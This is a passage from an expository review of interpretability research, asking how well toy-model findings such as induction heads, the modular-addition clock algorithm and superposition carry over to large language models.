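Here k(j) is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The blended key contains information about the previous token without needing an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed. Deeper models improved earlier in training than they did without the change.

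The induction head is simple enough for mathematicians to study how it forms. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training moves the weights within a space of 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length.

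That law can't be applied directly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training sequences grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million. Under the law, this 250-fold increase would multiply the delay by 250², or 62,500. But the developers lengthened the sequences in stages, so induction heads could have formed while the sequences were still short. Ordinary text also repeats names and phrases within a few sentences, which a minimal task may not do.

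Position encoding is the first of two other departures that affect how an induction head could work in a frontier-scale model. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each absolute position to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't use this kind of head because its rotary encoding adds no such vector. A toy with absolute positions could therefore learn a mechanism that its target cannot have, even though both would continue "Ada" with "Byron".

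DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses compressed attention and keeps separate keys only for the latest 128 tokens. The circuit in the two-layer toy model needs a separate key for "Byron", so an induction head of the original form could work within that window. To repeat a name from 50 pages earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to recover a single token from an entry that merges several, and the toy model doesn't show how it might do that.

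### From causal to correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning means using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part better, without changing the weights.

The measure is a model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that comes next. A result of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as much probability at the later position.

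The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. Trott found similar timing for heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first half of the circuit.

Ablation gives stronger evidence than timing. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared. Removing them from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads play a main role. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, where they rated the evidence weakest.

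| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The decline has a lot to do with MLPs, which the smallest models lack. In an attention-only transformer, the effects of heads roughly add up, so removing a head cleanly measures its share of in-context learning. The measurement is no longer clean once MLPs can combine those effects. A strong result is therefore more likely in the smallest models, partly because they are easier to analyze.

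The researchers had about 15 checkpoints for each large model, and events that coincide at that resolution may not be closely linked. They also suggested an alternative explanation, that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are just one of several results. A large model has room for many more such combinations than a small one.

The more direct evidence from large models in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is a set of individual heads from a 40-layer transformer with 13 billion parameters. A head counted as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raised the score of the token it attended to (copying).

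One head that met this definition also worked across translations of the same sentence in English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next even though the word order differed. Another learned a small code from example lines, each of which paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number from 0 to 3 that stood for the combination of categories. When the model had to predict the number, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. It often ignored lines that shared a word but had a different combination.

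These examples show that a 13-billion-parameter model has induction heads and that some of them match meanings as well as exact tokens. But the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. So even when a large model shows the same attention pattern as the toy model, its full circuit may extend beyond two heads.

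The remaining argument was continuity. The curves for small and large models looked alike on every measure, so the researchers argued that a change in the mechanism would probably have shown up somewhere. But they warned that large models often behave very differently from small ones. They also noted that much could change inside a model after the jump even though their measure, a single number, stayed flat.

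### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

Something important did change later in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. The user gives a model several examples of a task, such as "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo", and then a new case, "Kenya". A head that strictly follows the rule A B … A → B can't supply the right answer, "Nairobi", because the prompt contains no earlier "Kenya" to look up and no "Nairobi" to copy.

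*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered a rival explanation. A function vector is a compact representation of a task. Researchers compute it by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, such as naming capital cities. When they add the vector to the model's activations, the model performs the task even if the prompt contains no useful examples. In GPT-J, an open language model, the most influential heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Some were induction heads. Others attended in the same way on few-shot prompts but not on repeated random tokens, the usual test for induction.

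Yin and Steinhardt compared the two explanations in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention the head gave to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

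For the function-vector score, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts:

score = f(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − f(y | shuffled prompt)

where f is the model's output for the correct answer y. A head scores highly if its average output is enough to tell the model what the task is.

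The researchers classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked just as high on function-vector score.

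When Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads by score alone, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. To account for this correlation, they repeated the experiment but spared any head in the top 2% for the other mechanism. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads was still very damaging, and the gap between the two effects widened as the models got larger.

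In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. A researcher who studied only that model could reasonably have concluded that induction heads explain half of few-shot learning, which would have been badly wrong for a model a hundred times larger. Yin and Steinhardt say their results challenge strong versions of universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same mechanisms.

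The two groups also measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the older measurement, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models of 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. So induction heads help a model predict running text, while function-vector heads help it pick up a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues had mentioned both meanings of "in-context learning" and chosen the one based on loss, but readers can't tell which meaning a paper uses just from seeing the term in its title.

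The toy models missed the second mechanism because it forms later in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. At 2.1 million tokens per step, that is roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Many of the function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. A toy model trained on a few billion tokens would therefore have induction heads but not yet function-vector heads.

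Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then largely replaces it. They also consider that heads which appear to switch from one mechanism to the other may actually perform both at once. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still harms performance a lot. Neither explanation is established. Testing the first would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

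The evidence for this trend has limits. Function-vector scores do not rise steadily with model size, even though the damage from removing function-vector heads does. Llama 2, one of the largest models in the comparison, has unusually low scores, and Yin and Steinhardt don't know whether its architecture is responsible. Their second experiment also left intact every head in the top 2% on both scores, so it shows only that induction heads matter little if they aren't also strong function-vector heads. A head that does both jobs could still matter a great deal. An earlier ablation study that they cite found that removing induction heads from a model with 66 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy, but it didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

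Induction heads remain important when the task is to find a pattern in repeated symbols. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models had to learn the structure of synthetic token sequences from the prompt alone. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. The larger model may have had a second way of doing the task, or the researchers may have missed some of its induction heads.

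Like small models, larger transformers contain heads that find and continue repeated sequences, at least up to 13 billion parameters. Causal evidence from models of up to 3 billion parameters supports the claim that these heads are essential for learning patterns in repeated symbols. The claim that they are the main source of few-shot learning does not hold above a billion parameters. It was a natural inference from small models, and Olsson and colleagues labelled their version a hypothesis, but later writers often repeated it as a finding.

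### The same algorithm in different heads

Few-shot learning might be unusual in changing so much with model size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that simpler tasks were much more stable. They also used the Pythia models, so a difference in model family can't explain the contrast.

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on four tasks in models of up to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those of up to 2.8 billion. The first task was the sentence about John, Mary and the drink, which Sun and Toneva later used to compare Pythia with GPT-2. In the second, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the third, it had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and in the fourth, a pronoun that fits a name.

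Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints per model, far too many to analyze by hand. The researchers therefore used an automatic method that estimates how much each connection between components matters to the task. Starting with the most important connections, they looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance when they fed misleading input to everything outside the set.

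For the sentence about John and Mary, researchers worked out by hand the three-step algorithm used by the fully trained model with 160 million parameters. First, induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) then use this to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. Finally, the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Copy suppression heads help by lowering the score of the name that occurs most often.

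Tigges and colleagues tested whether other models and checkpoints use the same algorithm by measuring how much of each step depends on the heads thought to perform it. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the step, so a score of 100% would mean that the named heads account for the whole effect. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. They stayed stable throughout training once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

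The heads themselves were much less stable, although performance hardly changed as their functions shifted. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 that recognises sequences, such as the days of the week, lost that function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

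Two researchers studying the same model at different checkpoints could therefore publish different lists of heads while describing the same algorithm. In Trott's terms, the heads match in function but not reliably in position, even within one network.

Circuits in larger models also had more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. The larger models' circuits included heads that detect duplicate tokens, but the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model did not. Sun and Toneva conclude that this small model can stand in for the one with 2.8 billion parameters. That seems right for the outline of the algorithm, but not for identifying every component of the larger circuit.

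A component's role can also differ between model families. Earlier researchers found that copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2's performance on this task by lowering the score of the correct name. In Pythia, they help by lowering the score of the incorrect name. In both families, the heads suppress whichever repeated name the model already predicts, so whether they help depends on the output of the earlier layers.

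On this task, Pythia models that differ in size by a factor of about 17 use the same algorithm. They implement it with some of the same parts, but each head is in a different position.

The agreement depends on how coarsely one describes the algorithm. If the named heads account for 50% of a step's effect, the other half comes from heads that nobody has described. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can learn, and all but the weakest model performed about equally well. A large model gains little from a better method if the small model's method already works. Few-shot learning leaves more room for improvement, which may be why its mechanism changes and this one doesn't. The researchers expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, could show different trends.

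Frontier models are best known for those harder tasks. A small model that can't do a task has no circuit for it to compare with a large model's, so the evidence that algorithms stay the same as models grow comes only from tasks that both can do.

### Addition on a circle

The other standard example, and the most completely understood, is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

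At first the network memorised the training problems and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation.

A 12-hour clock works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 6 means turning the hand 240 degrees and then 180. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2.

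The network uses five such clocks at once. On each, the number a is at the angle

w · a, with w = 360° · k / 113

where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. These five values, the key frequencies, are the ones this particular network settled on in training.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which equals 17 modulo 113. On the clock with k = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees, after subtracting full turns. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after subtracting another full turn, which is the position of 17 on this clock.

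A network can't add angles directly, because it stores each number as a sine and a cosine. The attention and MLP layers combine these with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

For this example, that gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A matching identity gives the sine.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest, at 1, when c is the correct sum. A single clock can score a wrong answer almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, for example, 25 scores 0.998 because it is almost exactly one full turn from the correct answer, 17. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five clocks. These scores all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel out elsewhere. If the clocks count equally, 17 gets a total of 5, while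 25 gets 1.40 and 18 gets −1.97.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this in several ways. When they removed the five key frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved the network's performance. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowered the loss on the test problems. Few explanations of a trained network are as complete, and there is little doubt that this one is faithful to the network it describes, but these tests don't show whether it applies to other networks.

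The algorithm also helped to explain the network's sudden success. The researchers measured the loss with only the key frequencies, and then with everything except them, and saw the circuit form long before test accuracy rose. The network memorised the problems, gradually built the circular mechanism alongside the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. Accuracy jumped during this last stage. The network did not grok without regularisation (here weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights).

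### Does the clock generalize?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock, and reports that networks with a similar structure often learn a different one, the Pizza. Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention were enough to change which method it learned, and the transition was sharp. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and some learned even more complicated solutions.

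All of these networks add correctly, so their answers don't show which method they use. Since a modest change in width can change which algorithm a one-layer network uses, a claim that a 61-layer language model uses the Clock needs direct evidence from that model.

Networks trained on modular addition also differ in how many frequencies they use. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found between three and eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, but networks with a single MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or 56 for addition modulo 113. The paper nevertheless argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits.

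The Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in their individual operations, even though they come from closely related toy models. They may still match at a more abstract level. A more abstract claim is more likely to hold in another network, but it is less useful for deciding where to look and what to ablate.

None of these experiments includes a language model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly list modular arithmetic as a result about toy models. Unlike a language model, the networks only do addition, so no other task competes for their neurons, and they are trained on the same few thousand problems up to 40,000 times. Both differences could favour a single general solution over several partial ones.

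The toy model's task differs from a language model's in a way that matters regardless of what training does. In the toy, every number is a single token and the sum wraps around at 113. A language model has to do ordinary addition, often on numbers that span several tokens. If each token holds up to three digits, as in Trinity Large, the model has to add each group of digits and carry a 1 to the next group whenever the total reaches 1,000.

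Rotation could produce the three digits of each group, because they are a sum modulo 1,000, but it can't produce the carry. For example, 734 + 567 = 1,301 needs a carry and 100 + 201 = 301 doesn't, yet both sums end at the same angle on any clock that turns a whole number of times per 1,000. A language model that used the Clock for its digits would need another mechanism to tell these cases apart, so the toy model's algorithm could be at most part of how it adds.

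## How well does the toy model of superposition describe large models?

A network that only adds numbers modulo 113 can represent them as angles on a few circles, but a language model has to fit people, places, grammar, programming languages and much else into a residual stream a few thousand numbers wide. Interpretability researchers think it does this through superposition, by giving features overlapping directions. The standard account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which trained small networks on synthetic features.

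### Compressing features and rebuilding them

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, S is the same for every feature.

The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the network gives to feature i. It then uses the same matrix in reverse to rebuild the list:

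x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and b holds one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It represents how much a real network's predictions would improve if the network kept track of that feature.

Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

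x′ᵢ = max(0, ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ. Without the ReLU, interference always increases the loss more than representing an extra feature reduces it, so the network represents only the m most important features. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when feature i is absent, because the output is still zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. The remaining errors occur when several features are active at once, which happens less often as features get rarer.

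Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

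The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. Suppose the features are equally important, the bias is zero, and each feature equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

With W = [1, −1], the compressed value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. The outputs are correct in both cases. The network fails only when both features are active. They then cancel out, so both outputs are 0 and the squared error is 2. If the features are independent and each is active with probability 0.1, this happens with probability 0.01, so the expected error is 0.02.

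The alternative W = [1, 0] ignores the second feature, so its error is 1 whenever that feature is active. Its expected error is 0.1, five times that of superposition.

Now suppose that the two features always occur together. Each still has probability 0.1, but W = [1, −1] fails every time they appear, so its loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is worse than ignoring one of them. A shared direction, W = [1/√2, 1/√2], has zero loss because when both features are active, h = 2/√2 = √2 and each output is √2 × 1/√2 = 1.

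| Weights | Independent features | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, −1], opposite directions | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 |
| [1, 0], second feature ignored | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2], shared direction | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each feature is equally common in all three columns. Only how often the features occur together differs, and this determines whether the best arrangement puts them in opposite directions or the same direction. The assumption that features are independent therefore largely determines the geometry.

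Frequency and importance also matter. If independent features each occur with probability p, opposite directions give a loss of 2p² and a shared direction gives p(1 − p), so a shared direction is better once p exceeds 1/3. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported a similar solution in the original model when the features were common and both important, even though they were uncorrelated. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, then at p = 0.1 opposite directions give a loss of 0.01(1 + I) and ignoring the second feature gives 0.1 × I, so ignoring it is better when I is below 1/9. Elhage and colleagues saw such abrupt switches in trained networks, where a small change in sparsity or importance could move a feature from being ignored to sharing a dimension.

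With more features the arrangements become more elaborate. In networks with 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. To see this, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a pentagon gets 2/5. The measured values clustered at such fractions. The researchers wrote that this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that this geometry would.

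### The model's assumptions

| Assumption in the basic toy model | What a language model has | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Features occur independently | Many features that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas" | Distortion |
| Every feature is equally rare | Tokens that range from very common to very rare | Distortion |
| A feature is one number along one direction | Some properties, such as the month, that seem to form a circle | Distortion for those properties |
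| The network has to rebuild its input | A model that has to predict the next token | Distortion |
| The network stores features but computes nothing from them | Attention layers and MLPs that compute new features | Omission |

Treating features as independent is a distortion rather than an omission, because a researcher who generates synthetic features has to give them some correlation, and zero is wrong for real text. By contrast, the basic model has no component that could combine two features into a third, so it gives no information about how large models do this.

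Some of the toy model's conclusions hold despite all five departures. It shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if some interference is acceptable, and this remains possible with correlated data. The claim that features spread out to avoid one another fails the test for false equivalence, because the shared direction in the table works better as soon as the features occur together.

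### Neurons that respond to several features

Elhage and colleagues' main argument that real networks use superposition was that it would explain the old puzzle of why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. When the researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model, some neurons in that layer represented a single feature and others a mixture, often in the same network. The share of mixed neurons rose as features became sparser. Similarly, researchers had found more polysemantic neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Those layers presumably detect rarer features, such as floppy ears, whereas early layers detect edges.

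However, polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because they also arise when features don't overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, yet a later layer can recover each feature perfectly.

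The survey therefore defines superposition by the features' directions rather than by the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. In the example with W = [1, −1] and independent features, the ReLU recovers 89% of each feature's variance from the compressed number, while a linear decoder can recover at most half. The ReLU's share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. So a claim that a language model represents some number of features in superposition is incomplete unless it specifies how the model or the researcher decodes them.

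### Does overlap explain why larger models do better?

The strongest quantitative comparison with language models is in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Liu, Liu and Gore wanted to explain scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They kept the toy model's architecture but made some features much more common than others, and used up to 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

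Liu and colleagues also found a way to control superposition directly. With enough ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. When they reversed the effect, pulling every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features, with overlaps. They call the first regime weak superposition and the second strong superposition.

Under weak superposition, the loss came from the features that the network left out, so how it changed with width depended on how quickly feature frequencies fell off. Under strong superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to width for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

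The explanation is geometric. If a network places ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, κ is close to 1/√m. For 50,000 vectors it is 0.031 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.015 in 4,000, so quadrupling the width halves the overlap. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, which falls to a quarter. This breaks down if a few features are far more common than the rest, but Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies in real text are not skewed enough for that.

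They then examined open language models from four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. Every token had a direction of non-zero length, which they took as a sign of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy to fit a line.

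They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C / m^α + constant

where the constant depends on the model family and the text. The exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published figures for another family, Chinchilla, they derived 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy model predicts 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition and that this is an important mechanism behind scaling laws.

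The overlap data don't show that training arranged the large models' tokens as it arranged the toy models' features. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't give every token its own dimension. The 1/m trend is also what random vectors would produce, since their average squared overlap in m dimensions is exactly 1/m. Liu and colleagues had stronger evidence in the toy models, where the overlaps of the well-represented features were usually more even than those of random vectors.

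The agreement in the exponents is more impressive, but wider language models are usually also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in the transformer layers, which their toy model leaves out. They argue that developers choose depth and width so that the two parts of the loss shrink at similar rates. If so, an exponent near 1 is consistent with their theory, but a loss driven by depth could produce the same exponent.

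They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers. A law that depends only on width can't account for what the experts contribute in a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, either.

Tokens also differ from the features that interpretability researchers look for. The head has a row for "Paris" but none for sarcasm or a bug in code. The evidence covers only one matrix at the end of the network, and features in the middle layers could be arranged differently.

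### Correlated words and a circle of months

In language models, related features tend to cluster together, and researchers have found the months of the year arranged in order around a circle. Neither pattern looks like the pentagons and opposite pairs of the original toy model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlations between features could explain the difference. They kept the toy model's architecture and replaced the invented features with words.

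One experiment used the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text, leaving out common ones such as prepositions. Each input covered a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded a 1 for each word that appeared there and a 0 for each word that didn't. The network trained on 1.6 million blocks, learning to compress these 10,000 numbers and rebuild them. As in the toy model, the researchers knew what every feature was, but now the features had the correlations of real text.

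With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle, with words like "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they tend to appear.

This is because interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and have similar directions, each helps reconstruct the other when both are present. The shared direction in the two-feature example works the same way, with each feature supplying half of its own output and its partner supplying the other half.

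This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared entries of W sum to 1 for [1/√2, 1/√2], compared with 2 for [1, −1]. Prieto and colleagues calculate that, in general, this sum must be close to the number of features to filter out interference, but only close to the number of dimensions to exploit correlations. The difference is tenfold for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, which is why weight decay favours exploiting correlations.

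In the toy model, weight decay made the network drop rarer features when the features were independent, as in Liu and colleagues' version, but it pushed related words together when the data were real words. A researcher using the toy model to predict how weight decay affects superposition in a language model would therefore get a different answer depending on which data they used.

Prieto and colleagues also produced both geometries with synthetic data by varying the number of dimensions in the network. They used 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in the original toy model. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and the ring was no longer visible in the weights. So correlated features form a circle only when the network has few enough dimensions.

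Elhage and colleagues had already seen part of this in their experiments with correlated features. The network kept these features at right angles if it had room, put them side by side if it didn't, and merged them into one direction when it had very little room. They had started by assuming that features were independent, but the network's equations don't require this. The mismatch with language models came mostly from the toy model's data, and changing that data removed much of it.

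Correlations also affect how consistent the geometry is between networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares toy models trained ten times on the same kind of data. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of features overlapped in each network, then correlated these measurements between runs. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated with one another. For 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80. When features are independent, chance mostly determines which ones overlap. If the correlations in text constrain a language model in the same way, two models trained on similar text might confuse the same features, which the original toy model gives no reason to expect.

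The circle of months is compatible with the assumption that features are directions. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, each month has its own direction, and the twelve directions lie around a circle. One could instead treat "month" as a single feature whose value is a position on the circle. Such a feature needs at least two dimensions, and the basic toy model has none like it because each of its features is a single number. The same is true of other features that trace out a curve or surface (a manifold), such as the angle of an object in a picture.

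A researcher who finds a circle of months in a language model can't tell from its shape whether it reflects how often months occur together, a computation on dates, or both. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues also places numbers on circles, but it does so because rotation performs the addition. Its training problems pair the numbers without any seasonal pattern that could bring neighbours together. Prieto and colleagues accept that structure can appear without correlated features, and to account for it they distinguish features that encode presence from features that encode a value.

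### From storing features to computing with them

The basic toy model omits computation, but Elhage and colleagues also built a version with a layer of 40 neurons, trained to output the absolute values of 100 features that can be negative. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without any neuron being shared.

When the features were dense, each neuron processed a single feature, and the less important features had no neuron. As the features became rarer, more neurons processed several features. When each feature was active on only one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network still computed useful approximations.

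In one network, two features share a neuron. The neuron weights the first feature by 2 and the second by −1/2, then contributes to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive 0. Another neuron prevents this error by pushing the second output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero. If instead the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the neuron's value is 1/2. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an error of only 1/4.

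This shows that computation in superposition is possible, but computing an absolute value involves only one feature at a time, while language models have to combine features. The neuron described earlier, which responds only if the text contains both an open bracket and a question word, is a simple example of combining features. Elhage and colleagues themselves asked whether absolute value was representative or a special case.

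Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Adler and Shavit on families of tasks that combine true-or-false features, only a few of which are true at once. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family needs a wider layer than one that only stores the answers. The number of features a layer can store would therefore overestimate the number it can compute. The result covers particular families of tasks, and nobody has shown how close a language model comes to such limits.

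### Interference weights in a small transformer

Overlapping features also create connections that are of no use to the network. If two features have overlapping directions, a later component that reads one also picks up a little of the other. Calculating connection strengths from the weights then gives a link between that component and the second feature, even though the two may be unrelated. Researchers call these links interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines them as connections that pass through the residual stream between interpretable components and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

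The three Anthropic researchers trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. The simplest connections run straight from the current token to the scores for the next one. There are about 16.8 million of these (4,096 × 4,096), but the two matrices that determine them contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't adjust one connection without changing others.

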